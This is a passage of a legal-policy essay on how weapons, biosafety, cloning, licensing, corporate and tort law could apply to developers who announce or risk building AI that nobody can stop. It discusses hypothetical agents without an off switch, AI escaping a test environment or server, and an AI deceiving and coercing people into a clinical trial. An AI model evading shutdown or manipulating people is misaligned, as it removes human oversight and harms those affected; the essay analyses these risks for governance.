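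The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to make or keep germs or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people, justifies their type and quantity. Tuzmukhamedov notes in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* that the treaty does not define "peaceful purposes" and has no system for verifying compliance.

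The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works in a similar way. Article II, which the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC* reproduces, treats toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and requires the type and quantity to fit the permitted purpose. A water company can therefore keep chlorine to disinfect reservoirs, but a laboratory could not plausibly claim to hold five tonnes of sarin for testing gas masks, because the tests would need far less.

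This approach has the advantage of covering substances nobody had thought of when the treaty was written. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 was not on the convention's lists of chemicals at the time, but it was still a chemical weapon because somebody had used it as one.

### Two grades of biological weapons offence

Treaties bind governments, so each country needs its own criminal law to punish individuals. The main American statute on biological weapons, section 175 of title 18, contains two offences that treat purpose differently.

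Section 175(a) of the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) covers anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a germ, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". It also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. Section 175(c) defines "for use as a weapon" to include any purpose that isn't peaceful, so prosecutors don't have to identify a target.

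Section 175(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to knowingly possess a germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies in the circumstances. Prosecutors need not prove that the person planned to hurt anybody, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

Congress added this lesser offence in 2001. In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post. Possessing them was not yet a federal crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for giving the supplier false details.

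Courts may resist reading such laws very broadly. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the car door, letterbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose wording covered any toxic chemical she held for a purpose that was not peaceful. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant to treat a local assault as a chemical weapons offence. A judge might similarly refuse to apply a broad AI weapons law to a student whose chatbot behaves badly.

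### A purpose test for AI

Section 175 covers germs, toxins and the means of delivering them, so it does not apply to an AI merely because nobody can stop it. A legislature could copy section 175(b) and make it a crime to possess an AI system of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies.

A jury would have trouble applying the word "quantity" to AI, because no figures exist comparable to those for poisons and pathogens. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each country to one tonne in total of its most dangerous listed chemicals, and American rules let a researcher hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering. A prosecutor can also ask a microbiologist how much anthrax a vaccine laboratory needs. An AI developer's computing power is easy to measure, but the same chips can train a weather model or a hacking agent. Counting copies of a model means little if anyone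 can make a thousand more in an afternoon.

"Type" is more promising, because an agent with no off switch is unusual and a court could ask why anyone would need one. The small team might answer that its customers want a service no government can censor, much as supporters of cryptocurrency mixers argue. A university might want to study such an agent inside a sealed network. That reason seems better, mainly because other people could still cut the power, but a jury would have no established practice to compare it with.

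The purpose test also fails to address whether anyone can control the agent. A germ weapon is dangerous chiefly because somebody wants to use it on people. The small team has declared that nobody will be able to stop its agent, but it wants the agent to earn an honest living and could sincerely call that a peaceful purpose. The large company hopes for new medicines, so it would have an even better claim. A law based on section 175 would help against either developer only if it explicitly excluded giving up control from peaceful purposes, or allowed it only under certain conditions.

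### Nuclear weapons and smallpox

Motive is mostly irrelevant under American nuclear weapons law. Section 2122 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful for anyone to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, with an exception for authorised government work. A physicist who built a bomb to frighten governments into disarming would be as guilty as one who meant to sell it.

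Purpose matters only in how the law defines the object. The U.S. Code defines an atomic weapon as a device whose "principal purpose" is use as, or for developing, a weapon, a prototype or a test device. A nuclear power station also splits atoms, but that isn't its principal purpose, so its owner needs a licence instead.

Under section 2272, violating section 2122, or attempting or conspiring to do so, carries at least 25 years in prison. Motive matters more for some lesser offences, such as running a nuclear facility without a licence. The maximum for those is normally ten years, but it rises to life if the offender intended to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

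Congress has treated the smallpox virus in the same way as the atomic bomb. Section 175c bans possession of the virus for any reason, unless the health secretary has authorised it.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove about purpose | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon, § 175(a) | Use as a weapon | Up to life |
| Unjustified possession, § 175(b) | That no peaceful purpose justifies the type or quantity | Up to 10 years |
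| Smallpox virus, § 175c | Nothing | 25 years to life |
| Atomic weapon, § 2122 | Nothing about the person's motive | 25 years to life |

The 2026 bills on superintelligence likewise punish building it, whatever the builder's motive. But a ban of this kind needs an object that people can recognise. Physicists can recognise a bomb, and the smallpox statute covers a virus derived from the main smallpox strain if it has more than 85 percent of that strain's gene sequence. Nobody can yet measure how close a half-trained model is to being uncontrollable, though it is easier to check whether it lacks an off switch.

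A legislature could also use the lesser nuclear offences as a model, making it an offence to release an unstoppable agent and raising the sentence for developers who had said they wanted it to do harm. A developer who had not said this would still be guilty of the basic offence.

### Research with peaceful aims

*Dual-use research* has a peaceful aim but could produce results that cause serious harm. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn how a pandemic might start, but critics worried that others could use the work to cause one deliberately.

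The US government has overseen such work mainly through conditions on research grants. A policy issued in May 2024 combined the earlier systems for dual-use research and for experiments that might make a germ more likely to cause a pandemic. It also greatly lengthened the list of germs and experiments that needed review. Universities prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025.

President Trump signed an executive order the day before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It also called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a germ more harmful or more contagious. In June the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research,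 gave institutions twelve days to review their projects and report any that qualified, according to Elliott (2025).

The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a germ resistant to treatment or able to infect new species. Federal agencies may not fund an experiment that could seriously harm society and "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes. They may fund work that merely has the potential to produce one, but only if an independent body first reviews it and finds that it isn't in the forbidden category. An outcome that experts think possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

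The old suspension continues until each agency implements the new policy. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, still showed NIH's guidance as pending and the affected projects as paused.

### Expected results matter more than motive

The word "seeks" makes the researcher's aim relevant. A laboratory that set out to make a virus more contagious would be covered even if it was likely to fail. But the other two parts of the test don't depend on aim. A team that wants only to develop a vaccine also can't receive federal money if its method carries a substantial risk of producing a more contagious virus.

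The test depends less on motive than it did in 2025. The definition in the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) covered research that would "seek or achieve" a listed outcome. A laboratory that took a large risk but neither sought nor produced a harmful result could have argued that this definition did not cover its research, but the 2026 policy does cover it.

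The wider test has critics. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research.

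The main sanction is loss of funding. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls within the definitions, and someone who knowingly lies to obtain a grant may owe the government three times its losses under the False Claims Act. A public declaration could be important evidence of such a lie, for example if a scientist certified that he was not trying to make a virus spread faster and later said on a podcast that he was.

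A laboratory that takes no federal money is largely outside the system. The policy "strongly" encourages such laboratories to adopt similar oversight, and failing to do so may affect future funding. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping this research at every American organisation would need a new statute. Purely computational work is also mostly exempt, even if it designs a new germ, as long as nobody proposes to make the germ and no foreign entity on the government's list of concerns is involved.

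### Richard Seed announces a clone

The closest historical parallel to the small team may be Richard Seed, a physicist from Illinois. In January 1998, less than a year after Scottish scientists revealed Dolly the cloned sheep, Seed said publicly that he would open a clinic and clone a human. He called cloning "the first serious step in becoming one with God". He hoped to start before Congress could pass a ban and said he would go abroad if it did.

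Seed had a doctorate in physics and some experience in fertility research, but no clinic and very little money. He was not obviously about to break any law. President Clinton called for a ban within days.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed that it already had the authority to stop Seed. It argued that cloning a person would involve a medical product, so Seed would need the agency's permission to try it on a patient. In October 1998 it told research review boards that it would not give permission while serious safety questions remained. Some lawyers doubted that an embryo could be a drug or a biological product. No court decided the question, because Seed never raised the money or cloned anyone.

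Congress did not pass a ban on human cloning. A Senate bill failed a procedural vote, 42 to 54, in February 1998 after scientists and patients' groups objected that it would also outlaw medical research on cloned embryos. The House passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not. Some states acted on their own. California already had a temporary ban by 1998, when Michigan and Rhode Island passed their laws. Michigan's carried up to ten years in prison.

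Britain acted quickly when it found a similar gap. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones, while the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori was talking openly about cloning babies. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Prosecutors would not have to prove why a doctor had done it, and the ban did not cover laboratory research.

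### He Jiankui says nothing

Unlike Seed, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui told only a small circle of colleagues and advisers about his experiment. He edited the genes of human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. The public learned of the experiment in November 2018, after twin girls had been born, and a third child was born later.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. It found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents. China had guidelines against starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, but they carried no criminal penalty, so the court convicted the three men of practising medicine without a licence. China has since made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime.

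Seed's announcement gave the authorities years of warning, but he could not do what he promised, whereas He Jiankui succeeded without giving any warning. A law triggered only by a declaration would have covered Seed but not He Jiankui. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason to doubt that people who declare dangerous plans are the most likely to carry them out.

### Borrowing from these rules for AI

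The wording of the 2026 research policy is the most useful part to borrow. A rule for AI could cover development that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a system people cannot stop. The small team's announcement would show that it seeks one. The large company does not seek one, but its test results and admission could show a substantial risk of achieving one. The rule would not affect the essayist, who develops nothing. Experts would still disagree about which risks are substantial, as they already do about research on viruses.

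The policy's reporting duty would also apply well to AI. Researchers who realise that their work may have entered the forbidden category must stop immediately and notify their funder within 24 hours. Such a duty might have helped at OpenAI, where one team saw a warning sign weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would not help with an escape that nobody had noticed.

The threat of losing research grants would do little to deter AI developers. The small team has no grant to lose. The large company may have government contracts worth keeping, but investors and customers can pay for its research. Biological rules also benefit from physical bottlenecks that software lacks. Someone trying to clone a human needs human eggs, a laboratory and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy, and anyone involved might refuse or call the police. The small team needs only a rented server and can copy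 its agent without help. Training the large company's models, however, takes vast numbers of chips, which are much easier to track.

The authorities in both human cases could also rely on existing permission requirements. The FDA could argue that Seed needed its approval, and the Shenzhen court could point out that He Jiankui was not licensed to practise medicine. Nobody in the US or the UK needs a general licence to build an AI, so a prosecutor or regulator could not act against the small team for lacking one.

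## Refusing or withdrawing a licence

Where the law requires a licence, the state can stop someone without proving wrongdoing, because applicants must show that they qualify. In many fields they must pass a *fitness test*, which looks at their character and willingness to obey the rules. A regulator can easily refuse someone who has publicly promised to break those rules. But a legislature would have to create a licence for AI developers before the test could apply to them.

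### How fitness tests work

The US Department of Transportation may certify an airline only if it finds the airline "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service. In *Boston-Maine Airways Corp. v. United States Department of Transportation* (2009), a federal appeals court listed the three things the department checks. The airline must have the necessary managerial and technical skill, have enough money to start without undue risk to consumers, and be likely to obey the law. The department calls the last requirement *compliance disposition*. An airline that no longer meets the standard must lose its certificate.

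The court took this list from a 1994 decision about ATX, a new airline founded by Frank Lorenzo, who had run Continental and Eastern. The department refused to certify ATX, largely because of the safety and compliance problems at those two airlines. Lorenzo had not said he would break any rules, so officials had to predict his behaviour from his record.

Under section 2133 of title 42 of the US Code, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues commercial licences to applicants who are "equipped to observe and who agree to observe" its safety standards. It must refuse any licence that would, in its opinion, endanger national security or public health and safety. In 1980, after builders at a Texas nuclear plant had intimidated quality inspectors, the Commission warned the plant's owner that giving up responsibility for the work, or failing to keep informed about it, could be reason enough to deny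 it an operating licence. The owner changed contractors and eventually got the licence.

Even trucking and bus companies face a mild version of the test. Under the U.S. Code, anyone can complain about a carrier's registration on the ground that the carrier "fails or will fail to comply" with the rules, so a complaint can rest on a prediction.

A developer's public declaration that it intends to build uncontrollable AI makes it much easier for a regulator to predict whether the developer will follow the rules. The regulator can act on the declaration earlier than a prosecutor could, and with less proof. If the applicant says the declaration was only a boast, the regulator can ask for a written commitment to the rules and decide whether to believe it. The regulator may also reasonably worry about the judgement of someone who boasts about breaking safety rules.

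However, an intention is evidence of unfitness only if it conflicts with a rule. The small team's website would amount to a promise to break a law that required every AI agent to have an off switch, but it would not conflict with a law that required only disclosure.

### Beliefs and the bar

American states also test the character of people who want to practise law, and disputes over these tests have shown how far a licensing body can inquire into an applicant's opinions.

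Sara Baird passed Arizona's written bar exam but refused to say whether she had ever belonged to the Communist Party or any organisation that advocated overthrowing the US government by force. The state's bar committee stopped processing her application. In *Baird v. State Bar of Arizona* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled five to four in her favour. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said that a state may not exclude someone from a profession solely because they hold certain beliefs or belong to a particular political organisation.

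On the same day, in *Law Students Civil Rights Research Council v. Wadmond*, the Court upheld New York's screening of applicants, again by five to four. New York had asked the narrower question of whether applicants had joined a group *knowing* that it advocated violent overthrow and, if so, whether they had the "specific intent" to further that aim. Justice Potter Stewart, who cast the deciding vote in both cases, objected to Arizona's question because it also covered people who had joined a group without knowing its aims.

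Illinois was stricter with Matthew Hale, the leader of a white supremacist group called the World Church of the Creator. Hale passed the bar exam in 1998 and said he could honestly take the lawyer's oath. The state's character committee refused him a licence anyway, mainly because it thought his active campaign for racial discrimination was incompatible with a lawyer's duties. The Illinois Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1999, and the US Supreme Court declined in 2000. One Illinois justice thought the case raised serious constitutional questions.

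The refusal of Hale's licence is a weak precedent for denying people licences because of their opinions, since neither court ruled on whether the committee had been right. The decision does look wise now, because Hale was later convicted of soliciting the murder of a federal judge.

A licensing body for AI would be safest following New York's approach. It could ask applicants whether they will keep the shutdown command that the rules require, and refuse anyone who says no. It should not ask whether they think machines ought to replace people, because many people might say yes and still obey every safety rule.

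### The permission an AI developer needs today

None of the main AI safety regimes requires a developer to get permission before building or releasing a model. Only the EU's allows a regulator to take a model off the market afterwards.

| Regime | Can anyone refuse permission in advance? | Can anyone withdraw a model later? | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Over 10²⁶ training operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million a year |
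| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | No | Similar to California |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, the European Commission | Normally over 10²⁵ training operations |
| White House Accord | No | No | The six companies that signed |

The operations in the table are the individual calculations used in training, a rough measure of a model's scale.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. A company that announced it would ignore its plan, and then did so, could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general would have to bring the case, and the law doesn't allow the state to keep the model off the market in the meantime.

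New York came closer to creating a power to refuse. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill in return for amendments that removed this prohibition and made the act more like California's law. Large developers will have to tell a new state office who owns them, but the office cannot refuse a developer on the grounds that its plans are dangerous. They will also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California and the EU's code of practice set deadlines that vary with severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

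In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached the threshold, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. The Commission can evaluate the model and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it. A provider that refuses can face a fine. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. It can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is capable enough.

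A declaration of intent to build uncontrollable AI would give the Commission a good reason to begin an evaluation. But the Commission's decision would depend on the model's risk and the provider's compliance, and the Act has no general test of the provider's character. The Act also largely does not cover research on models that a company has not yet put on the market.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, President Trump published it on 29 September 2026 with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They point out that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and stronger internal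 controls. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. An auditor could embarrass a company by reporting that it had lost control of a model, but could not revoke the company's permission to operate, because the company never needed permission.

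The federal government also reviews some models before release. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that the White House issued an order in June asking companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release, after dropping an earlier draft that would have required 90 days of testing. The review framework was confidential, and in September advocacy organisations jointly asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

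### Bills that would create a power to refuse

S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, resembles a licensing law. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 4 of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar anyone from deploying such a model without taking part in the programme and handing over whatever the department requested, including the code, training data and weights. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. Deployment includes releasing an open-source model, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

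The bill would require developers to take part in testing before they deploy a model, but no provision blocks a model because of its results. If the department found that a model would probably escape, it would have to write a report and recommend containment measures, and the developer could still release the model. Within 360 days the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing requirements, but it would need another law to give it the power to refuse a licence.

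Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on the bill in September 2026, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill has not left committee and will expire in early January.

A draft by three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, would go further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer who had publicly boasted about removing an AI system's off switch would struggle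 to provide that proof. The senators had not published a text when the talks stalled in late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Days later, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would license the auditors who inspect the largest developers, but not the developers themselves. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities when catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also create a public register of large developers, according to the online essay *Congress moves at tech pace*.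 The government could use the register to find whom to contact in an emergency, but developers would not have to pass a fitness test to be listed.

Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill would also apply to existing systems. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, the bill would generally cover AI developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from it. A covered company that declared its model had no off switch would be admitting a violation, which could cost it up to $2 million a day.

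A true licensing scheme would need a rule for when the regulator is slow to decide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which a government evaluator must test models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if it misses its deadline. The evaluator's influence would depend on having enough staff to meet its deadlines. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal would be safer, but it would leave careful developers waiting behind reckless ones. The new department in S. 5493 would also have to choose between these rules.

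### Government contracts and data centre permits

A government can refuse to buy from a developer even if it can't refuse a licence. Federal contracting officers already check whether a supplier can do the work and has a satisfactory record of integrity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the Trump administration has made control over AI a term of national security contracts. An AI system must be "controllable when it drifts", and the government must be able to disconnect it when it goes wrong.

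The small team's agent could never meet that standard, but the team has no reason to bid. Losing a contract could be expensive for a large company, though it could still sell to everyone else, as Anthropic did after the Pentagon excluded it.

Data centre permits affect private customers too, because the largest models need huge buildings with their own power supplies. But permit laws usually limit the reasons for refusal. American zoning law generally regulates how people use land, regardless of who they are, and pollution permits regulate emissions. When xAI sought permission to run gas turbines at its Memphis data centre, the dispute was over air pollution. The county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025. A council could reject a data centre for being too noisy, whatever its purpose, but would probably lose in court if it rejected one because it disliked the owner's views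 on superintelligence.

### Dissolving the company

The law lets people create companies, and the state can sometimes dissolve them. Delaware lets people form a corporation for any "lawful business or purposes", and its attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. In 1890, New York's highest court upheld the forfeiture of a sugar company's charter because the company had joined a monopoly.

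Modern courts are reluctant to dissolve an organisation for misconduct. In 2022 a New York judge rejected the state attorney general's attempt to dissolve the National Rifle Association over executives' alleged misuse of its money. He reasoned that dissolution required harm to the public, and that the alleged wrongdoing had mainly harmed the association and its members. The case for dissolving an AI company that endangered the public would be stronger in that respect, but the company's lawyers would point out that no law forbids what it is building.

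English law offers more room for argument. The Companies Act 2006 forbids forming a company for an unlawful purpose, and courts have not limited "unlawful" to crimes. In 1980 the High Court cancelled the registration of a company that Lindi St Claire had formed to provide her services as a prostitute. Prostitution was legal, but contracts for it were void as contrary to public policy. The Attorney General could argue that a company formed to release an unstoppable agent is also contrary to public policy. The argument would be new, and judges are cautious about extending public policy to new cases.

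A minister can also ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest under section 124A of the Insolvency Act 1986. The company need not have broken the law, though most cases concern businesses that mislead customers or investors. The small team's announcement would help show what its company was for. A liquidator could then take over the bank account and cancel the server contracts. However, the founders could start again without a company, and the liquidator could do little about copies of the agent that were already paying their own bills.

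State officials can get more by bargaining when a company needs something from them. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, the company needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring in 2025. It committed, among other things, to let a safety committee keep the power to halt the release of a model. The officials could ask for this only because of OpenAI's unusual history, and they would not have the same leverage over an ordinary start-up.

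### The three cases under a licensing system

The essayist needs no licence to write. If the essayist later applied for a licence to build AI, *Baird* suggests that the regulator could not refuse it merely because of the essays, but could refuse it if the essayist would not agree to follow the safety rules.

The small team would fail a fitness test under any law that required an off switch, but it might never face such a test because it is below the thresholds in current law. S. 2938 could still cover the team, because the bill counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer. If the team heavily altered a downloaded model that another company had trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it might have to take part in the bill's testing. It could then release the agent regardless of the test results.

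The large company, which is well above the thresholds, would pass a test of willingness alone because it sincerely promises to follow the rules. But airlines must also be "able", and nuclear operators must be "equipped" to meet the safety standards. An airline that told the regulator it might be unable to steer its planes would not get a certificate, however good its intentions. Under a licensing law with the same wording, the company's admission that it may lose control would be a strong reason to refuse it a licence, or at least to withhold one until it showed that its controls worked.

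## Damages and injunctions

Even where the law doesn't require a developer to have a licence, anyone the developer injures can sue for *damages*, money to make up for the injury. The rules come mainly from tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless driving and trespass. Someone who wants to prevent an injury must instead ask for an *anticipatory injunction*, a court order that stops conduct before it causes harm.

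### Negligence, recklessness and intent

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers at a company ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company may have to pay damages if it failed to take reasonable precautions, even though nobody there wanted the worm to escape.

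A declaration of intent to build uncontrollable AI could help victims claim damages in two ways. Courts generally don't award damages for injuries that nobody could have foreseen, and a developer who has promised an unstoppable agent would struggle to argue that its escape was unforeseeable. The declaration also shows that the developer left out the off switch deliberately.

The large company's admission that it may lose control is less useful for showing that it failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A court could easily ask why the small team left out an off switch, but it might never ask whether the large company should have been building superintelligence.

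If the developer was reckless, the victim may also get *punitive damages*, which punish the defendant and deter others. In California the victim must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a collision. According to evidence at trial, managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable but decided against cheap improvements. English courts award punitive damages in only a few situations, such as when the defendant calculated that the profit from a wrong would exceed any compensation.

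Intentional torts require more. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair as a woman was about to sit on it, and she broke her hip. Washington's supreme court held that he would be liable for battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit there, even if he meant her no harm. The small team's announcement doesn't show that the team was substantially certain anyone would be injured. It would if the team had added that the agent would empty strangers' bank accounts when it ran out of money.

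### How proof of intent can cost the victim money

Liability insurance usually excludes injuries that the insured expected or intended. California's insurance code also forbids insurers from covering a loss caused by the insured's wilful act, and the state's courts don't allow insurance for punitive damages.

Suppose the small team has almost no money but carries a $1 million insurance policy, and its agent does $1 million of damage. A victim who proves negligence can probably collect the full amount from the insurer. If the victim proves the team intended the damage, the court may award more, but the insurer can refuse to pay. The victim's lawyer might therefore prefer to say little about the team's most alarming statements.

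| Claim | State of mind the victim must prove | Punitive damages | Usual insurance position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | None, only a lack of reasonable care | No | Covered |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a serious risk | Possible | Compensation often covered; some states bar cover for punitive damages |
| Intentional tort | Wanting the result, or substantial certainty of it | Possible | Excluded |
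| Strict liability | None | Only with proof of worse fault | Covered |

Insurance may also be unavailable for the largest risks. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the whole insurance industry to underwrite.

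### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under *strict liability*, a developer would have to pay for harm it caused regardless of its intentions, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and to keeping wild animals.

According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and therefore subject to strict liability, consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, whether the activity is socially valuable and whether it is unusual. Van der Merwe and colleagues think advanced AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous. Courts also typically refuse to apply this rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its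 possession.

A company's public statements could still be evidence about the activity. If the large company says that even its best methods may not keep a model under control, that is evidence that reasonable care can't remove the danger. The small team, by contrast, could reduce the danger by adding an off switch. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Posner refused to impose strict liability on a chemical company after a railway tank car leaked a toxic liquid near Chicago. Care could have prevented the leak, so he thought negligence law was adequate. On that reasoning, the small team might be liable only for negligence while the large company is strictly liable, even though the small team's announcement was more reckless.

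England has a narrower version, from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The rule covers exceptionally dangerous things that escape from the defendant's land. It protects only interests in land, so it wouldn't compensate anyone injured by an AI that "escaped" from a data centre.

### Weil's proposal for near misses

Even strict liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. A company with $10 billion to lose will lose the same amount whether its AI does $20 billion of damage or $10 trillion. Weil calls a risk *uninsurable* if the harm would be too large for any practical damages award to cover. He proposes that courts make developers pay for these risks when a smaller accident reveals them.

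Weil gives the example of an AI that runs a clinical trial, struggles to recruit participants honestly and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them. Weil would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took by deploying a system willing to deceive and coerce people. A more cunning system might have waited for a chance to escape human control.

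The size of the award depends on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe:

punitive award = loss from a catastrophe ÷ near misses per catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion, and releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the cost, is $100 million. Under ordinary liability the developer would expect to pay only $100,000, because it could pay no more than $10 billion. It would save money by skipping a $1 million precaution that removed the whole risk.

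Weil compares a world with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe to one with only 10. With the invented figures above, his proposal would work out like this:

| | 1,000 near misses per catastrophe | 10 near misses per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this release causes a near miss | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Award needed after a near miss | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Amount the developer can pay | $10 billion | $10 billion |
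| Punitive damages it should expect to pay | $100 million | $1 million |

If near misses are frequent, the developer faces the full $100 million cost of the risk and will buy the precaution, but if they are rare, it faces only 1% of that cost. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do with drugs.

American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to Weil's awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the patients in Weil's example received $2 million in compensation, a $10 billion punitive award would be 5,000 times that. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who aren't in the lawsuit. Weil's awards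 would mostly reflect danger to such people.

Someone also has to sue, and Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to do so over the intrusion there, although it looks like the sort of warning Weil has in mind. A court would then have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Executives usually give figures for AI as a whole, which limits the value of the developer's own figure, however tempting it is as evidence. If a chief executive puts the risk at 25%, the court still doesn't know how much of it comes from the model that manipulated the patients.

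### Whether liability discourages safety research

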